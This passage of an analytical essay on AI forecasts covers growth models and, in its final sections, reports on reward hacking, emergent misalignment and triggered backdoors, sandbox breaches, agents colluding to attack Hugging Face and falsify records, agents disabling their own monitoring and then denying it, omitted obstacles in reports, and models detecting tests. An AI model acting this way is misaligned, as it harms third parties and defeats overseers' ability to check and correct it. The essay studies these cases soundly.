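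The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, they had their own answers to the same questions, and there were only two papers. But other groups found something similar. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, reports on nine agents that wrote 135 follow-up papers to existing science. None of the papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who had proposed the projects, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

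Some evidence points the other way. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), from the same project as the two-paper experiment, reports that an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The work was long and messy, though the goal was clear from the start. The gap seems to be more in judgement than in handling long tasks, and none of these tests shows how long it will last.

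### Common ground with the authors of AI 2027

At a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. Much of the article depends on the concept of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply, and that can learn and adapt as the best people do.

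| Subject | Both sides agree | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | It would not be a normal technology if it came within ten years, but AI is one until then | It will probably come within ten years | It is not coming soon, because it needs long contact with the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI may outscore experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | Some show how close automated AI research is | High scores don't mean AI can replace workers, and people will stay better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
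| Everyday tasks | AI might still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | The flaws will probably be gone within ten years | They will probably last much longer |
| Importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | It will soon matter more than any earlier technology | It will follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | It is essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | It helps, but other controls can manage much of the risk |
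| AI that improves AI | A secret burst of progress would be dangerous | An intelligence explosion is likely | A lack of real-world data, among other things, could hold it back |

They also agree that today's AI must not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers, and they want governments to hire people who understand the technology. Both think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.

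The statement makes the dispute harder to settle, because if both sides expect the world to look fairly ordinary until strong AGI arrives, an ordinary-looking year is not evidence for either of them.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics also complain that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as reproducing bias or spreading false information. People can hold this view whether or not they find extinction plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor have a different main worry, that drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work, points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

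In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits, then said how worried they were about various dangers.

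The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. People were much more concerned about present harms whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide. It is weaker evidence about legislators, journalists and funders, who have limited time and money. Reading a few headlines in a survey also may not have the same effect as years of coverage.

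### What adoption in 2026 can test

Daily life in 2026 still fits the normal-technology view. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". A talk in the newsletter How to Think About Technology describes the adoption of generative AI as so ordinary that it is boring. But *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would have little effect on daily life at this point.

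AI companies are a harder case for the position, because their staff understand the tools and can reorganise their own work without waiting for a regulator. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours without human help. They fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. The obstacles that slowed electrification have not slowed these firms much. Defenders of the position have to show that other industries can't copy these firms quickly, and that agents this good at engineering will continue to lack the judgement to direct research.

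Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers not to count new breakthroughs against their thesis, because it is about AI's effects, not its capabilities. That is fair only if they say what evidence would count against it. The 2025 guide says they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and the joint statement says their view will have failed if companies build and deploy strong AGI within ten years. Both signs might come too late to be very useful.

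Medicine could provide an earlier test of Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. In surveys that the guide cites, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. The theory is compatible with a much higher figure today, because the doctor still decides. It would be harder to defend if hospitals and their regulators let AI make the diagnosis alone within a year or two of its becoming good enough, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect that step to take decades.

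## How fast machines could take over work, and how fast the economy would grow

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to do most paid work, while *AI 2027* predicts it will take years. Both forecasts combine how quickly machines learn to do people's tasks with how quickly the economy grows as a result. These two speeds can differ widely. Some economists who think AI is improving very fast still expect growth to stay close to 2% a year for a long time.

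### What machines can do in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures fairly directly how fast machines could take over office work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often evaluators rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

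Unless clients can tell in advance which projects will fail, they have to check all of them, which uses up part of the time they saved, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean they can hand over 41% of their work. Freelance projects also come with a brief, whereas in many jobs the hard part is working out what the brief should be. Even so, the agents' score rose from about 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months.

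AI now does a large share of the work in AI research, but much less of the work of directing it. It writes most of the code at the leading companies, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested couldn't turn a research question into a good paper.

The evidence on physical work is thinner. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite Moravec's paradox: tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. People find walking, seeing and handling objects easy because these abilities evolved over millions of years, while chess draws on no such preparation. Self-driving cars show how long it can take to automate a task that looks easy. Jones points out in slides from May 2026 that more than twenty years have passed since driverless cars completed a desert course set by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

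Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak in 2026, thinks robots are much closer. The blogger argues that their software already learns about as well as people do, that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering, and that robots will match a typical person at general labour around 2030. The blogger cites two projects from 2024 in which robot arms learned jobs such as tying shoelaces and folding laundry. These projects are good evidence that software can make up for clumsy hardware, but they don't show that a robot could do such work all day in unfamiliar houses, or do it more cheaply than a person, which full automation requires.

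Firms may also be slow to adopt machines that can do the work. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the spread of computer vision, which lets machines do tasks that depend on seeing, such as inspecting parts. Training a system for one task costs the same whether a firm inspects a thousand parts or a million, so large firms gain from it first. The model projects that 23% of American firms will have automated such tasks by 2035, and that these firms will employ 60% of workers. A system that needed no special training would spread faster, because small firms could use it too.

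### The intelligence explosion and the limits of compute

All of this would go faster if AI took over the research that improves AI. I. J. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and it drives the plot of *AI 2027*. It would happen only if better AI supplied more and cleverer researchers fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of the research. Each improvement takes more research than the last because the easiest discoveries come first.

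In Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy, the growth rate of the stock of ideas is proportional to research effort divided by the cube of the stock. Each time the stock doubles, research effort therefore has to rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate. Growth keeps accelerating if a doubling of ideas lets the economy supply more than eight times as much research, and settles down if it supplies less. The cube comes from earlier work on many kinds of research, and AI algorithms may be easier or harder to improve than this figure implies.

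AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas by training and running models. Ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. *AI 2027* accounts for this, so its AI coders speed up progress only fourfold at first. People who expect an explosion reply that smarter researchers would choose better experiments, and that more efficient algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs.

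In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence relevant to both arguments in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If progress came mainly from larger training runs, it could go no faster than companies could build chip factories and power stations, but a company can run a better algorithm on chips it already owns.

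That makes a rapid explosion more plausible, but it doesn't remove the limit. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The compute used to train a finished model doesn't include the experiments researchers ran to find the method, so a training run that needs little compute can follow a search that needed a great deal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Companies were also adding chips and staff during those years, so that figure can't show how fast algorithms would improve if AI did all the thinking and the number of chips stayed the same.

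### Weak links

Even explosive progress in AI might do little to raise economic growth at first. Neither electricity nor the internet lifted American growth above its long-run trend of about 2% a year. Today's desktop computers have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but their users' productivity has risen far less. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without the great inventions. AI could be the next such invention, keeping growth at 2% a year for a while without raising it.

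Jones explains this by weak links, essential tasks that are still done slowly and so limit total output, however cheap the other tasks become. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded because cold weather had made some rubber seals brittle, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. Jobs have weak links too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones notes that weak links also make an economy easier to damage.

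The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti write total output Y as a combination of the amounts Y₁, Y₂ and so on of each task. With σ for the elasticity, and tasks of equal importance, the formula is:

Y = (Y₁^r + Y₂^r + … + Yₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, r is negative, so any task done in infinite amount adds zero to the sum, and output depends entirely on the tasks that are still scarce.

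With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1 divided by the sum of 1/Y₁, 1/Y₂ and so on. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, with one worker on each producing one unit. The sum is 10, so output is 0.1. If machines can do nine of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, those nine terms fall to zero, the sum falls to 1, and output rises tenfold to 1. It can go no higher while the workers stay where they are. If the nine displaced workers move to the tenth task, that task produces ten units and output rises to 10, a hundred times its original level.

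More generally, if tasks that account for a share s of spending become free and no workers move to other tasks, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table shows the result for several cases, with output as a multiple of its starting level. The figure for cognitive labour uses Jones and Tonetti's assumption that such work receives half of all pay, or a third of national income.

| What becomes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
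|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive labour, a third of the economy | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% of equal tasks, while workers stay put | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 90% of equal tasks, once workers move to the rest | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |

Free software therefore adds between 1% and 6% to output. Free cognitive labour adds about a fifth at the low elasticity that Jones and Tonetti prefer, but more than triples output at an elasticity of 0.75. At an elasticity of 1 or more, no task is essential, and free software alone would make output infinite. Much of the disagreement about growth is over the value of this elasticity.

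Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Most studies of how easily firms swap machines for workers find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those values already include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. Spending on computers also suggests a low elasticity. Computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to about 3% now, although they became vastly more powerful. If extra computing could easily replace other things, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it. This is good evidence about the computers of the past 25 years, but weaker evidence about machines that can do the tasks that limited the usefulness of those computers.

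The same formula also applies to an AI laboratory. Suppose half its budget pays for researchers and half for compute. If AI supplied unlimited thinking and the amount of compute stayed the same, research would go at most twice as fast if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute were 0.5, and about 1.35 times as fast if it were 0.3. The fiftyfold speed-up that *AI 2027* describes would require an elasticity of about 0.85. A forecaster who expects an intelligence explosion on existing chips therefore has to believe that good judgement can replace most experiments.

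### Two simulated futures

To turn the formula into a forecast, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past. They asked ChatGPT to list tasks that an industry has needed since at least 1950 and to estimate how automated each one was in different years. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, they took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

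Machines have improved at the tasks they do at least three percentage points a year faster than people have, but most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks. If machines had kept improving but taken on no new tasks after 1950, growth in private business's total factor productivity (the part of output growth that doesn't come from adding workers or equipment) would have been 87% lower.

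Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of private business, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so the equations stop describing a real economy at that date.

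The explosion happens only if machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth in both simulations ends up close to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the slow simulation, this makes no visible difference for about 75 years, so we couldn't tell from growth figures over the next few decades whether an explosion was coming.

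Growth in the model eventually explodes if a certain ratio is above 1. To calculate it, Jones and Tonetti divide the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year by 1 − σ, add the 0.5% improvement in people, and divide the total by the economy's growth rate, which they take as 3% including population growth. If σ, the elasticity, is 0.3, the boundary is about 1.75% of remaining tasks a year. Machines take over 1.7% a year in private business, just below the boundary, and about 4% in the computer industry.

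A tiny error in the measurement could therefore put the slow simulation on the explosive side, but the explosion might be extremely distant. Jones and Tonetti approximate the wait in years as 1 divided by the product of the initial growth rate and the amount by which the ratio exceeds 1. At a ratio of 1.05 and initial growth of 2%, the wait would be a thousand years. At the computer industry's ratio of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2%, it is 23 years, although weak links lengthen it to about forty years in the full simulation.

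These numbers are uncertain, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call their measurement of automation "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The January 2026 version of their paper put the gain in income by 2060 at 19%, but they had cut that to 13% by March. Jones's slides from May show slightly faster growth in both simulations. The fast simulation also starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, a rate the American economy has not sustained since. If the change is only now beginning, the same assumptions would put the explosion later than 2060.

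Medicine could advance quickly even if GDP grows slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, argues that several extra decades of healthy life could matter more than higher output. This is broadly consistent with Amodei's forecast, since most of the items on his list are cures.

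### Whether bottlenecks would last

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little in the model is specific to AI and that a growth economist could have built it from familiar parts ten years ago. The model may describe past automation well, but it assumes that AI does not change the process of discovery.

Coey's first suggestion is that inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas improve machines by the same factor at every task, but in practice a task that was holding up the whole economy would attract enormous investment. This is a real gap in the model, but builders, hospitals and schools have had reason to save labour for a century, and the historical data already include whatever success they had. Coey's suggestion would change the forecast much only if AI made research on tasks that are hard to automate more productive,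 as well as more profitable.

Coey would also treat AI as a stock of digital workers, which companies could expand far faster than the human population grows. Jones and Tonetti already allow machines to do any task once the machines are cheap enough, so the dispute is about how good machines will be at the remaining tasks. A digital worker could draft contracts or run a marketing campaign, but it would need a robot body to rewire a house.

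Another objection is that the model leaves out the much shorter feedback loop that would arise if AI improved AI. In the model, the loop runs through the whole economy. Ideas raise output, some of that output pays for research, and the research produces more ideas, with no distinction between ideas about AI and other ideas. Coey adds that AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, so that the difficulty of making discoveries grows more slowly than it used to.

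Other economists have built models in which faster feedback overcomes weak links. Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) assumes that machines learn from data, and that data from one task can help them with the next. Data makes machines better at tasks they already do, lets them take on new ones, and doesn't wear out. Under these assumptions, growth explodes in finite time even when tasks are strongly complementary and extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, describes another model in which this can also happen if automation advances fast enough. So weak links alone can't rule out an explosion, but "finite time" can be very long, and the date depends on how fast automation actually advances.

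Coey also questions the assumption that either a person or a machine does each task. Many people use AI as a tool, and if it made nurses or electricians faster at the work only they could do, it would strengthen the weak links directly. Coey offers these points as extensions for others to build, citing economists' view that refuting a model takes another model.

The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts the formula but denies that people will remain the weak links for long. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to do for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. After that, the elasticity between human and machine tasks would hardly matter, and growth would mainly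 be limited by constraints such as energy. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest simulation in Jones's slides.

The logic is sound, but nearly all of the forecast depends on the robots. The blogger's main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete on a computer, and applying that trend to physical work is an extrapolation. Robots also have to be manufactured. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in less than three years, so its mines, factories and power stations would have to grow at roughly that pace too. Plan A's figure of about 85% growth by 2032–33 requires even faster construction.

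### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios to 2030

Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which presents three scenarios covering a much shorter period. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026. The team assigns no probabilities to the scenarios, which are meant to show people who disagree about AI what their assumptions would mean for the economy.

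A user of the model chooses how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it improves each task, and how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one. The model treats workers in cognitive occupations, such as managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, as exposed to AI, and all others, such as builders and electricians, as unexposed. People who lose cognitive jobs have to look for work, mostly in unexposed occupations, and a move such as from software engineer to electrician takes time.

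In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. GDP that year is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI, wages barely change, and unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3% higher by 2030, in line with what banks and consultants forecast in 2023.

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI and is growing by 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34% higher. Wages diverge because of the weak-link effect. As cognitive tasks become cheap, the economy's output depends more on physical tasks, and employers compete for the people who can do them.

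This scenario differs from the earlier estimate that making all cognitive labour free would raise output by only a fifth, because the two papers, which share an author, make different assumptions. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, and they let displaced workers move to other jobs and businesses add capital. The earlier calculation allowed neither adjustment.

Some of the model's omissions make the extreme scenario look milder than it might be. The model leaves out the further job losses that can follow when people who lose their jobs spend less. It also assumes that a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns the going wage there. Finally, it assumes no rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. If robots arrived sooner, the 34% gain for physical workers could shrink or disappear.

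The model also leaves little room for an intelligence explosion. Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% in all three scenarios, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take years to add up. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a low estimate, since they omit some of the ways in which research and automation speed each other up. So even their extreme scenario, in which AI does a very large amount of office work, is conservative about AI that improves itself.

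The team also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks and how widely people would use it. When the researchers put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. Politicians can use the survey to see what voters expect, but it doesn't show whether the public can forecast AI accurately.

### How past forecasts have fared

The writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was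 $100 billion in July. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI's abilities are about to level off, and it counts against the public's median expectation in the Anthropic Institute's survey. It is much weaker evidence about economic growth, because Todd scored benchmarks and company revenues, and revenue of $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti could therefore be right about the economy even if people were wrong about AI in the way Todd describes.

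The economic data so far don't show which scenario is unfolding. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labour market as relatively muted, even though its use has grown rapidly. They point out that people would see this both if the effects stay modest and at the very beginning of the extreme scenario. Almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027.

By 2030, growth should at least separate the extreme cases. An American economy growing by 15% a year would refute the slow simulation, and one still growing by 2% would refute the extreme scenario. Wages could give an earlier sign. If AI takes over office work while robots lag behind, electricians' pay should pull well ahead of office workers' pay. If both groups' pay starts growing more slowly than the economy, machines may be taking over physical tasks too.

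Surveys of what workers actually do could measure automation better than ChatGPT's estimates and help test Jones and Tonetti's model directly. They could show whether machines are taking over closer to 2% or 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. To test whether compute would limit an intelligence explosion, AI companies could compare how fast their algorithms improve with how much compute they use for experiments. If AI researchers kept speeding up progress while that compute stayed flat, the case for a compute limit would be weaker.

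According to Bayesian Investor's forecast, by about 2030 a robot should be able to walk into a half-renovated building it has never seen and rewire it for less than an electrician would charge. This forecast has the clearest test because it gives a date and a task that is easy to recognise.

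## Whether AI systems would do what people intend

Prosperity and extinction both require machines that can do nearly all human work, so the pace of automation mostly affects when either could arrive. A robot that could cheaply rewire any house, for example, would bring both closer. Which one arrives depends most on alignment. Alignment doesn't guarantee a good result, since a few people could use obedient machines to take power. But if the machines are misaligned and strong enough to overrule people, no treaty or citizens' dividend is safe, because people no longer decide whether to keep it.

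A weak AI system with the wrong goals is just a faulty product. All the evidence so far comes from systems too weak to take over, and much of the debate is about how far that evidence applies to stronger ones.

### How training can reward appearances

After a model has learned from human writing, developers train it further by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI, but it can only score what it can detect. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes ten tests could get a perfect score with a program that works, or with one that recognises the ten tests and returns the expected answers.

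If a grader gives zero to every shortcut it catches, training favours a shortcut whenever the chance that the grader misses it is greater than the chance that honest work succeeds. If the grader catches half of all shortcuts, honest work scores better on an easy task where it succeeds 90% of the time, but cheating scores better on a hard task where honest work succeeds 30% of the time. On an impossible task honest work never succeeds, so any grader that ever misses a shortcut rewards cheating. Developers can subtract points when they catch a cheat, but they can only punish the cheating they notice, which favours cheating that is harder to notice. As companies give AI harder work, honest work succeeds less often and the results become harder to check, so training favours shortcuts more.

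Developers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. METR (2025) catalogued examples from its own tests by reading the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. It concluded that the models know users don't want them to cheat "and cheat anyway".

### Bad habits that spread

Two experiments found that bad habits an AI system learns in programming can spread to unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the model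 seems to have learned from the deception rather than the code.

In another version, Betley and colleagues trained the model to write insecure code only when a request contained a trigger. The model then gave hostile answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat at programming, then trained it on some of the company's real training tasks where cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse elsewhere. In 12% of attempts, it sabotaged code that researchers wanted for detecting cheating. Ordinary safety training restored its good behaviour in conversation, but not in longer tasks where it worked as an agent. Telling the model during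 training that cheating was acceptable in this exercise worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

### Tests of the newest models

In November 2026 Anthropic tested its new Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5, so more capable models don't always behave worse.

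Even at a rate of 3.1%, an agent would have a 50% chance of breaking the rules at least once in 22 such scenarios, if the chance were the same and independent each time. Agents face far fewer temptations in ordinary work than in a test designed to tempt them, but companies use these agents on an enormous scale.

The older model's 39% also shows how much a favourable assessment can miss. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to an earlier model's.

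*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports mixed results for GPT-6.2 Astra. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Each omission is minor, but they are what one would expect from training that rewards appearances, because a report looks better when it leaves out a failure.

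### What agents did to real systems

The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of hacking skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 7–13 July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately shared an unauthorised message board. One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of the AI safety group Redwood Research, writes that the agent that set up the board had concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately. It may have been right, since METR estimated that 30–40% of the programs the agents had to attack could not be broken in the intended way. A fallible grader rewards cheating most strongly when the task is impossible.

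Within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers that obviously came from cheating, so they spent days trying to make theirs look honest. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scoring worked. Agents falsified records in more than 7% of the transcripts, though all the examples the investigators saw were easily noticed trial runs. Some agents ended their own attempts in order to gather information for the others. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scoring program.

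*The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer based on METR's data, counts at least 20 transcripts in which an agent questioned in its reasoning whether to take part in the attack or other cheating. In three, the agent considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but the company limited their investigation to the agents' behaviour related to the attack. They also couldn't run new tests on the internal model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They could therefore describe the agents' reasoning in detail but couldn't establish how training had produced it.

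Other incidents were smaller. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and with the model's usual safeguards against hacking turned off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. This suggests such events are rare, but it doesn't show how often they happen in ordinary use, because the transcripts came largely from tests and training. The company's first, smaller search had missed one of the four cases,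 and the larger search relied on Claude to review the suspicious transcripts.

Anthropic has given different explanations for its models' break-ins. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, it called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, according to a critic quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which covers three of the four cases and the AISI incident, Anthropic accepts that security failed but also identifies two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The second explanation is more convincing because a misconfigured test can explain how a model got onto the internet, but not why it used the connection to enter other people's systems.

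By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In a June incident, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. A few days after the October count, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no explanation that satisfied it, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). These cases show that agents can misbehave in these ways, but not how often they do, because OpenAI has not published how many tasks its agents completed without trouble.

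### Two readings of the same year

Some evidence supports an optimistic reading. After finding that Mythos 5 often left its sandbox, Anthropic released a stronger model that did so far less. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were clumsy, and they were trying to get a better test score, not power for its own sake. Glyn Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. On this view, companies gave agents impossible tasks, isolated them badly and didn't watch them closely enough, all ordinary mistakes that they can correct.

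Optimists also expect aligned systems to help align their successors, as in Plan A. There are early signs of this. According to Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026), Claude repaired all ten failures it was given but tried to cheat 2.4% of the time. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how errors build up from one generation to the next. If each generation had an independent 95% chance of passing on the intended goals, the chance of ten in a row doing so would be about 60%. The odds would be better if each generation also repaired some of the earlier mistakes, and worse if it learned to hide them, possibly without people knowing.

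Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the incident is "exactly what has been predicted", only more so. The agents attacked a company without being trained to, because it seemed useful for a goal they had been given. This is the instrumental reasoning that MIRI warns about. On this view, the modest motive is not reassuring, because a much stronger system could do much more damage in pursuit of an equally trivial goal. The incident also weakens the hope that many AIs would keep one another in check, since hundreds of agents joined in and none is known to have reported it.

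The message board shows that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without instructions, even when they are supposed to be isolated, so it is unsafe to assume that a misaligned system would act alone. It does not show that the agents had a lasting common purpose or wanted to escape human control.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test might behave well only because it is being tested. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the British government tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

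Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 test scenarios. That result would normally rule out a misbehaviour rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of the scenarios, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 are informative. Good behaviour in those 40 rules out only rates above about 7%.

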